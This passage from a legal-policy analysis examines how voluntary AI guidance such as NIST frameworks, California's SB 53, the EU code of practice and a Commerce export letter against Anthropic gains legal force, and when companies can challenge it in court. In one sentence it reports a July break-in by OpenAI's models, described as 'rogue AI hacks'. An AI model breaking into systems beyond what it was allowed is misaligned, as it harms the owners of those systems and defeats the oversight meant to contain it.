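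Colorado's 2024 law gave companies a much better reason to follow the NIST framework. It required those using AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They could show that care by running a risk programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also provided a defence for a company that discovered and fixed its own violation. To use it, the company had to show that it otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent.

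No company used either provision. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to take effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) doesn't mention NIST. It drops the duty to manage risk and requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

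The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A federal court had also ordered the attorney general not to enforce either version until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. A NIST defence became of little use once Colorado dropped the duty it protected companies from.

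### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies more directly to frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

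A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the developer doesn't have to adopt any particular one. It must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

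Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will run an uplift test of the kind NIST recommends before each major release, then skips the test for one model. It has broken its own framework and therefore state law, though it hasn't broken any NIST rule. A developer that wrote only that it "considers relevant national standards" has promised almost nothing, so it faces little legal risk. The law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

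The law refers to federal guidance more directly in its rules on reporting incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for these rules if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

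A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. It then satisfies the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal standards, even if those standards don't involve reporting to California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls this a safe harbour, but a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standards violates state law, even though the federal document by itself remains voluntary. The developer can leave the arrangement by revoking its declaration.

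This could quickly make a short piece of federal advice enforceable. But the October 2026 practices for handling incidents with AI agents would qualify only if they set standards about as strict as California's, and general advice to notify officials probably doesn't. The voluntary review framework is even less likely to qualify while it is unpublished, because the office would need to read the framework to compare it with its own rules.

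Designating a federal document also wouldn't fill every gap in the state law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Federal guidance could set a lower threshold for reporting, but developers would have little reason to opt in to stricter reporting unless federal officials already required it of them.

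In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of those choices is whether to accept federal guidance as a substitute.

### When a company breaks a public promise

Guidance can also gain legal force when a company claims to follow it. Under federal consumer law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC can act on a false claim about a voluntary standard just as it can on a false claim about a product's ingredients.

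In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary advertising industry code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so an AI developer's first false claim of compliance might lead only to an order not to repeat it.

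The Joint Commitment of September 2026 shows which promises carry the most risk. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had, the FTC would have a strong case. If the company sincerely planned to hire an auditor by 31 December and was a month late, the case would be much weaker, because missing a deadline doesn't necessarily make the promise a lie. The case would be stronger if the company kept advertising the promise after giving up on it. Investors might also sue over false safety claims in share offering documents.

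SB 53 makes this easier to enforce in California. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement misled a consumer.

Negligence claims work differently because the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often let juries consider voluntary standards as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". This is the firm's forecast about the June 2026 executive order rather than a finding from AI cases, but it fits how courts have treated industry practice in other fields.

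Following common practice doesn't guarantee that a defendant will win a lawsuit. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, the crews of two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and they lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer could likewise follow NIST's advice and still lose if the advice was plainly inadequate.

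Somebody harmed by a model would also have trouble proving causation. If a developer promised an uplift test and skipped it, the victim of a biological attack would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on it, and that this would have stopped the attacker. The broken promise would mainly help prove carelessness, which may be easier to prove than causation.

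In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is good advice for any one company, but if all companies follow it, they will promise less. The threat of liability makes specific promises more reliable, but it also makes companies less willing to offer them.

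### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has tied a voluntary document to binding duties more closely than any American state has. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

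The duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

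The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta's refusal to sign the code gave it some freedom in how it complies with the law but didn't exempt it from the law. The Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and it has warned them to expect more requests for information. A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to study it closely.

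For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

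The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not simply for departing from the code. However, a signatory that departs from the code loses its easiest way of proving compliance, and fines are now possible. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this delay matters little at the frontier because developers will have replaced most of those models by then.

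These powers are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

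It is still disputed whether the code will change models sold outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that it won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for Europe. The opposing argument is that signatories would use the safer model everywhere, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate European version would be expensive. The second argument seems stronger for safeguards added in training and weaker for documentation, which a developer can easily prepare for one market. It also assumes that developers will launch in Europe, and some might delay doing so.

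### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission also publishes guidelines on what the Act means. These are closer to American interpretive guidance than the code is. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so its reading matters a good deal to any company it might fine.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its broad abilities and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's guidelines add one by treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or audio. A small developer can use that figure to judge whether the Act's duties for such models probably apply.

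The guidelines restrict the Commission as well. In a 2005 ruling on fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the Commission wanted to pursue a developer that had stayed below the published figure, it would have to explain why that developer deserved different treatment.

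Guidelines can also broaden how a law is applied. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Mayer Brown points out that the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines also include realistic content showing something that "could exist". A company that publishes an AI-generated picture of an invented street protest might now need to label it. The company could argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond the Act's text, but adding the label is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

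### Frozen and moving references

A legislature that refers to guidance in a law has to decide whether later revisions will apply. If the law names one edition, the requirement stays the same while the technology changes. Federal regulations generally have to name a specific edition, and some workplace safety rules still cited industry standards from the 1960s decades later. If the law refers to the latest version, it stays current, but the people who edit the document can change the law's effect without a vote.

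| Binding text | Voluntary document | What happens when NIST or another agency revises it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 order to federal agencies | Cybersecurity Framework | Agencies must use "any successor document" |
| Ohio's data breach law | Cybersecurity Framework | Companies have a year to adapt |
| Texas AI law | NIST's generative AI profile | The most recent version counts at once |
| California's SB 53 | Federal guidance on incident reporting | The state must withdraw its approval if the standards become too weak |

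NIST added a sixth function, on governance, to the Cybersecurity Framework in 2024. This somewhat changed what agencies had to follow under a 2017 executive order, although no president had signed a new order. NIST could make a bad change in the same way, though few people would object to this one.

The Texas law is more exposed to politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. If NIST makes similar cuts to the generative AI profile, a Texas company could do less and still keep its defence, without a vote by the Texas legislature. The damage would be limited, because the defence is narrow and companies can choose another framework.

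A sudden improvement to guidance can also cause trouble. Defence contracts used to require whichever version of SP 800-171 was current when the Pentagon invited bids. Shortly before NIST published a third revision in May 2024, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep requiring the second, so that contractors had time to prepare. This kept the requirements stable, but contractors had to keep following an edition that NIST had replaced.

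SB 53 is flexible about guidance, but its own definitions are hard to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "lacks updateability". From 2027 a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The group wants a federal law that lets agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. This would be slower than revising guidance online, but it would give the public a chance to object.

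References can also give legal weight to documents that aren't suited to it. NIST's risk framework lets each company set its own tolerance for risk, so a law that protects companies for following it rewards them for having a process, regardless of how much risk they decide to accept. And if a sentence in the guidance may decide a lawsuit, companies will lobby harder over the wording, and NIST's drafters may avoid the precise recommendations that would help engineers most.

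For frontier AI, it is probably safest for a state or federal agency to approve each new version of the guidance after a short comment period, with the old version staying in force until then. California's clause is close to this, since its emergency office has to adopt a regulation before a federal document counts. The approving agency would need staff who understand the document well enough to notice when an edit has weakened it.

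## Can guidance be challenged in court?

When a company challenges a guidance document in court, the judge first decides whether the company has suffered the kind of harm that allows it to sue, and then whether the agency has made a decision final enough to review. If the company passes both tests, the judge considers whether the agency misread the law or should have gone through notice and comment. Lawsuits over voluntary documents often fail one of the first two tests.

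### Standing

A plaintiff has standing to sue if it has suffered a concrete injury, the defendant caused the injury, and a court order would probably relieve it. This is easy to show when an agency gives a company a direct order. With guidance, the harm usually comes from someone else who chose to follow it, so causation is harder to prove.

In 2011 a federal intelligence centre labelled Juggalos, the fans of the rap duo Insane Clown Posse, a "loosely-organized hybrid gang". Some of them sued, including a truck driver whom a state trooper had stopped because of the duo's logo on his truck. A trial judge thought they couldn't blame the federal government for what local police did. An appeals court disagreed in 2015 because the fans had plausibly alleged that police were acting on the federal report.

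The Supreme Court was stricter in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts.

A startup that OpenAI left out of the limited GPT-5.6 launch in June 2026 would have the same problem. It would have to show that officials caused its exclusion, when OpenAI might have left it out anyway. OpenAI could prove its own injury much more easily because it knows what officials asked for, but it agreed to the request.

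### Final agency action

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows courts to review only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and that decision settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency that an irrigation project endangered two species of fish. The Court held that the advice was final because the other agency, though technically free to ignore it, would then have lost its legal protection if the project harmed the fish.

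In two later cases, the Supreme Court let landowners sue immediately. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot that it considered protected wetland, with possible penalties of up to $75,000 a day. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps decided that land where companies wanted to mine peat contained protected waters. The government argued in both cases that the owners should wait until the agency took them to court or decided on a permit. The Court disagreed, because waiting would have forced the owners to choose between giving up a project they thought lawful and risking heavy penalties.

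Judges still disagree about when an agency's letter is final enough to be challenged in court. One recent case concerned a device that makes a car's brake light pulse four times before it stays on. After a four-year investigation, the federal road safety agency wrote to two distributors that the device broke a rule requiring "steady burning" lights, and that it would tell their customers, who were car dealers. Dealers would risk a penalty of up to $27,874 for each device they installed. Judge Grasz (2026) held for a divided court in *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* that the letters were final, because the agency had applied its reading of the law to a specific product and the threat would virtually stop dealers from installing it. The dissenting judge replied that the distributors could still sell the device, and that losing customers was only a practical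 consequence.

Who signs the letter also matters. *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not “Final Agency Action”* (Sheffner, 2018) describes a letter from Federal Trade Commission staff about telemarketing calls that use recorded clips. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that the letter wasn't final. The staff had given their own view, and the commissioners could still have taken a different one.

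By this reasoning, a developer could probably challenge a signed letter from the head of the export bureau declaring that a particular model needs a licence. It would have much less chance of challenging a general FAQ about exporting models.

An agency can't avoid judicial review just by acting informally. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later argued that he couldn't have meant this literally, since he had no power to order it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and treated the post as final agency action. The judge noted that the department could enforce the ban by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that disobeyed. She compared the post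 to an EPA press release about pesticide studies that the D.C. Circuit had treated as a binding regulation in 2003.

In *Parsons v. United States Department of Justice* (2017), the court upheld the dismissal of the Juggalos' lawsuit over being labeled a gang. The label may have caused them trouble, but they couldn't challenge it because it didn't require anyone to do anything.

### When guidance is really a rule

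If the agency's decision is final, a company can argue that the document is a legislative rule that the agency should have issued through notice and comment. Three D.C. Circuit cases show how hard it is to predict whether this argument will succeed.

*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) concerned aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in corn. The FDA had said it would act against corn containing more than 20 parts per billion, and called this limit a statement of policy. The court found that the agency was treating the limit as binding, because FDA officials had described it in mandatory language and told producers they needed an exception to exceed it.

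In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the court set aside an entire EPA guidance document that told state officials to consider demanding more pollution monitoring from factories and power plants. It did so because EPA staff and state officials were applying the document as if it were law, even though it ended with a standard disclaimer that it bound nobody.

*National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) reached the opposite result. The EPA had recommended limits on the saltiness of streams near Appalachian coal mines. Mining companies said they had no real choice but to comply. Judge Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, replied that state officials and companies could legally ignore the advice. If a company lost a permit, it could challenge that decision, and the EPA couldn't defend it by citing the guidance as law.

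The coal companies in the 2014 case were probably under as much pressure as the power companies in *Appalachian Power*. But the court looked mainly at the legal effect of the guidance, whereas in its 2000 ruling it had looked mainly at how officials used it. A frontier developer would much prefer the earlier approach, because the developer's best evidence would be about how guidance works in practice. It could point out that OpenAI waited for a green light in July 2026, and that the head of the export bureau then reminded companies of his "tools" for restricting their models. This evidence would count for little if a court looked only at legal effect.

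Even a company that wins in court may only delay the policy. If a court strikes down guidance because the agency skipped notice and comment, the agency can go through that process and adopt the same policy.

### The Education Department's letter on diversity programmes

On 14 February 2025 the Department of Education sent schools and universities a letter that applied the reasoning of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions to hiring, scholarships, housing and much else. The department said it would begin checking compliance after 14 days and warned that schools could lose federal money. According to a footnote, the letter "does not have the force and effect of law". The department published an FAQ about two weeks later, and in April it told state and local education officials to certify that they were complying.

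Teachers' unions and other groups sued. On 24 April, federal judges in New Hampshire, Maryland and Washington each temporarily blocked some or all of the policy, and the New Hampshire order covered the FAQ as well as the letter. In August the Maryland judge, Stephanie Gallagher, set aside the letter and the certification demand. She found that the department had skipped the required procedures and that the letter threatened teachers' freedom of speech. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2026.

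The letter failed in court despite the footnote, because the department had attached a deadline and a threat to what it called guidance. The ruling would help a developer if CAISI or the export bureau did the same. It would help less against a polite request with no deadline, even if the developer was equally afraid to refuse.

The case also depended on plaintiffs who were willing to sue. Most were unions and professional associations, which had less to lose from annoying the department than a university with large federal grants. The letter was in force for ten weeks before any judge blocked it, far longer than developers took to release GPT-5.6 and restore Fable 5.

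### What *Loper Bright* changed

A judge who reaches the question of what the statute means now gives less weight to the agency's view. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide the meaning for themselves. They can still consider the agency's expertise, and its view carries more weight if the agency has held it for a long time.

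*Loper Bright* weakened regulations more than guidance, because courts had mostly refused to give guidance *Chevron* deference since about 2000. The decision may even have made guidance slightly more attractive to agencies. Agencies that did the extra work of notice and comment used to get deference for their interpretation of the statute, and they no longer do.

Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered official position. They shouldn't defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one. This limit matters for the Anthropic letter because the export bureau had given exporters a different answer for years.

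### Official threats and free speech

Companies can also challenge an informal threat under the First Amendment, without having to show that a document is a rule. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of banks and insurers. After a school shooting in 2018, Vullo had published letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups.

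The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the allegations against Vullo were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials can criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't use their regulatory power to make private companies punish its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and power, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

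Anthropic used the same principle against the Pentagon's ban. The government argued that the dispute was only about contract terms, because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, citing *Vullo*. It found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, based partly on their own statements, such as Hegseth's remark that the company had "delivered a master class in arrogance".

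Anthropic did worse in a related case in Washington, where a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The company asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

These cases would help a developer if officials used model review to change a chatbot's political answers or to silence an outspoken chief executive. They would help much less if officials were sincerely worried about hacking, because testing a model's hacking ability isn't aimed at anybody's opinions.

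### NIST's framework and the unpublished one

A lawsuit against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework would almost certainly fail. NIST has finished and published the document, but a company that ignores it faces no legal consequence from NIST. If Texas denied a company a legal defence for not following NIST's generative AI profile, the company would challenge Texas's decision rather than the profile. A vendor that lost a federal sale over one of NIST's recommendations would likewise challenge the contract decision.

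The unpublished framework for reviewing new models is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer couldn't use the Act against Executive Order 14409. It would need to challenge an agency's decision, such as the NSA director's designation of its model as a covered frontier model. A designation would apply a standard to one product, as the brake light letters did. But the dealers in that case faced a fine, and the order attaches no penalty to a designation.

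A developer could argue in court that the real penalty is an export order. The export chief's July testimony is the best evidence for this, but a judge who followed *National Mining Association* would probably tell the developer to wait to sue until Commerce issued such an order. An official's September statement that work on "implementation" was continuing would also help the government argue that nothing was final.

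Secrecy makes a challenge harder, because lawyers can't easily show that a document binds companies when they haven't read it. A lawsuit can force disclosure. In the Pentagon case, the government had to produce the record behind its decision, and its whole explanation was a four-page memorandum. But a plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss first, and to do that it needs to know roughly what the framework requires. Protect Democracy's public records lawsuit may therefore be more useful for now, because it could reveal the text, although the judge in that case won't decide whether the framework is lawful.

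### The letter to Anthropic

In the June 2026 letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Lutnick told Anthropic that it "must submit an application" for a licence before exporting either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could easily have shown a court that it was injured and that the decision was final, but the export control statute would have made a challenge difficult.

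In Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempts Commerce's export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review and on notice and comment. A judge therefore can't set aside an export order merely because it is arbitrary or badly explained, which are among the most common grounds for overturning an agency's decision. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, states challenged a decision to loosen controls on computer files for 3D-printed guns, but the Ninth Circuit applied the exemption and held that Congress had ruled out review.

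A company can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials acted *ultra vires* (wholly beyond their powers). *Contrary to National Security* explains that to win an *ultra vires* claim, the company must show that the officials obviously misread the statute. FedEx tried this after Commerce held it strictly liable for carrying restricted goods. The court dismissed the claim, though the article suggests that FedEx might have done better under the ordinary standard. The D.C. Circuit heard a similar argument from Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court upheld the refusal to suspend the listing, according to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

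The exemption also weakens *Loper Bright* in export control cases. The Court based that decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from that section. Commerce's reading of the export statute may therefore survive even if a judge thinks it is probably wrong.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the person receives only the answer. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The main legal dispute about the letter is whether such access counts as an export.

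Under the export regulations, a company exports something when it sends it out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question does neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. In a 2016 rule, the export bureau explained that potential access to technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating the remote use of software as outside its controls. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

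The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the letter take this as a sign that Commerce doesn't already have that power. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Commerce would probably defend itself by pointing to distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving foreigners access to the model amounts to releasing the technology. The law review essay counters this well by noting that the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from one to something like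 its source code. If that risk doesn't make sharing a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot a release of the technology behind it.

Another defence is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a contract, unless Anthropic's filters were so poor that only a total ban would work. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit export law best, but a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not its customers.

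In the letter, Commerce cited as its authority a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A worldwide ban on foreign users is a strange fit for a regulation about particular countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to restrict chip sales to specific buyers, but considers the breadth of this one unprecedented.

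In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties also asked Lutnick whether he had followed the export statute's consultation and public notice process. If the process applied and he skipped it, a plaintiff would have a much stronger claim, because they could cite a specific requirement in the same statute that gives Commerce its power.

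Commerce would probably lose on remote access if judges decided the question afresh, but it has a fair chance of winning under the much more lenient test for *ultra vires* claims. The words "technology" and "release" are vague enough that a judge might find the letter's interpretation strained but not obviously wrong.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic didn't challenge the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the letter aside.

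Legion had a good case for standing. It says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On causation, its complaint alleges that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access only because the government threatened it, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This is much stronger than the evidence in *Murthy*, where the platforms might have removed the posts anyway.

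Besides arguing that remote access isn't an export, Legion claims that the models are "informational materials". Congress has barred sanctions imposed under a separate emergency powers law from restricting the movement of such materials, which include books and films. The export statute has no identical protection, so this argument depends partly on which law the court thinks Commerce was really using.

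Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. By early December, no ruling on the letter's legality had been reported. The government can argue that the case is moot, meaning that there is no longer a live dispute to decide. Legion can reasonably respond by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government took a man off the No Fly List and said it wouldn't put him back based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't do the same thing to him again. Lutnick gave less assurance than the government did in *Fikre*, because he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Anthropic. But Legion's case would still be stronger if it showed that it depends on the next model Commerce might restrict.

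### Why developers seldom sue

The obstacles to a lawsuit differ for each of the three documents.

| Document | Could a plaintiff show harm? | Is it final agency action? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Rarely | No | Companies can legally ignore it |
| Unpublished review framework | Perhaps a developer, or a firm left off the partner list | Probably not | Outsiders can't read it and officials call it voluntary |
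| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Congress exempted export controls from ordinary review |

Softer and less public documents are generally harder to challenge in court, though the letter is the exception. A phone call is even harder to challenge because it may leave no document.

Even a developer with a good case may prefer to negotiate. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's ban, which officials had announced as permanent, a full ruling took six months, though a judge had paused the ban earlier. When the export letter arrived, the company told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, and it had both models back within three weeks. Suing might have taken longer and would have annoyed the officials who were deciding whether to restore access. Parrillo's interviewees described the same reluctance to sue in industries that deal with their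 regulators for decades.

Negotiation helped Anthropic, but other developers learned little from it. Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that private letters ended the dispute and that the government never published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it. A court ruling would have given the next developer some idea of its legal position.

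Guidance is vulnerable in court when an agency tries to enforce it, because the attempt may persuade a judge that the document was a binding rule. But if companies do what an agency asks, it never has to defend the request in court, so the lack of lawsuits over model review is poor evidence that the review is lawful.

Customers, trade associations and states can sometimes sue when a developer won't, as the unions did over the Education Department's letter. Congress could also make export orders easier to challenge. ACUS, the federal body that commissioned Parrillo's study, recommended in 1991 that export controls get more public input and court review. It argued that the Administrative Procedure Act already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, so the government doesn't need a blanket exemption to protect real secrets. If Congress took this advice, a company in Legion's position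 could argue that an export order was unreasonable, without having to prove that officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

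## What survives a change of policy

Companies seldom persuade a court to remove guidance they dislike, but a new administration can remove it in a day. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Over the next six months, officials replaced two White House memoranda, withdrew advice on hiring and consumer protection, and told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. The table includes the AI Diffusion Rule, a binding regulation, for comparison.

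| Document | Issued | Undone | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | The new president revoked it | Documents that agencies had already finished, and the testing centre |
| Budget office memo M-24-10, on using AI | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | A new memo, M-25-21 | Chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses, testing of risky systems |
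| Budget office memo M-24-18, on buying AI | 24 September 2024 | 3 April 2025 | A new memo, M-25-22 | Terms on government data and on dependence on one vendor |
| Employment commission's advice on AI hiring tools | 18 May 2023 | January 2025 | The commission took it off its website | The ban on job discrimination |
| Consumer bureau's circular on algorithmic scores for workers | 24 October 2024 | 12 May 2025 | A notice withdrawing 67 documents | The Fair Credit Reporting Act |
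| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 26 January 2023 | Not undone; revision ordered 23 July 2025 | The White House AI Action Plan | The whole 2023 text, as of August 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (binding) | January 2025 | Enforcement dropped 13 May 2025; repealed November 2026 | A press release, then a new rule | Older controls on chip exports |

### What was left of each document

Executive Order 14110 mostly gave agencies tasks with deadlines, and many of those deadlines had passed by the time Trump revoked it. NIST had already finished one task, publishing its generative AI profile in July 2024. In 2026 the profile was still on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and Texas law now protects some companies that follow it. Commerce hadn't finished its reporting rule for large training runs, so the revocation ended that proposal.

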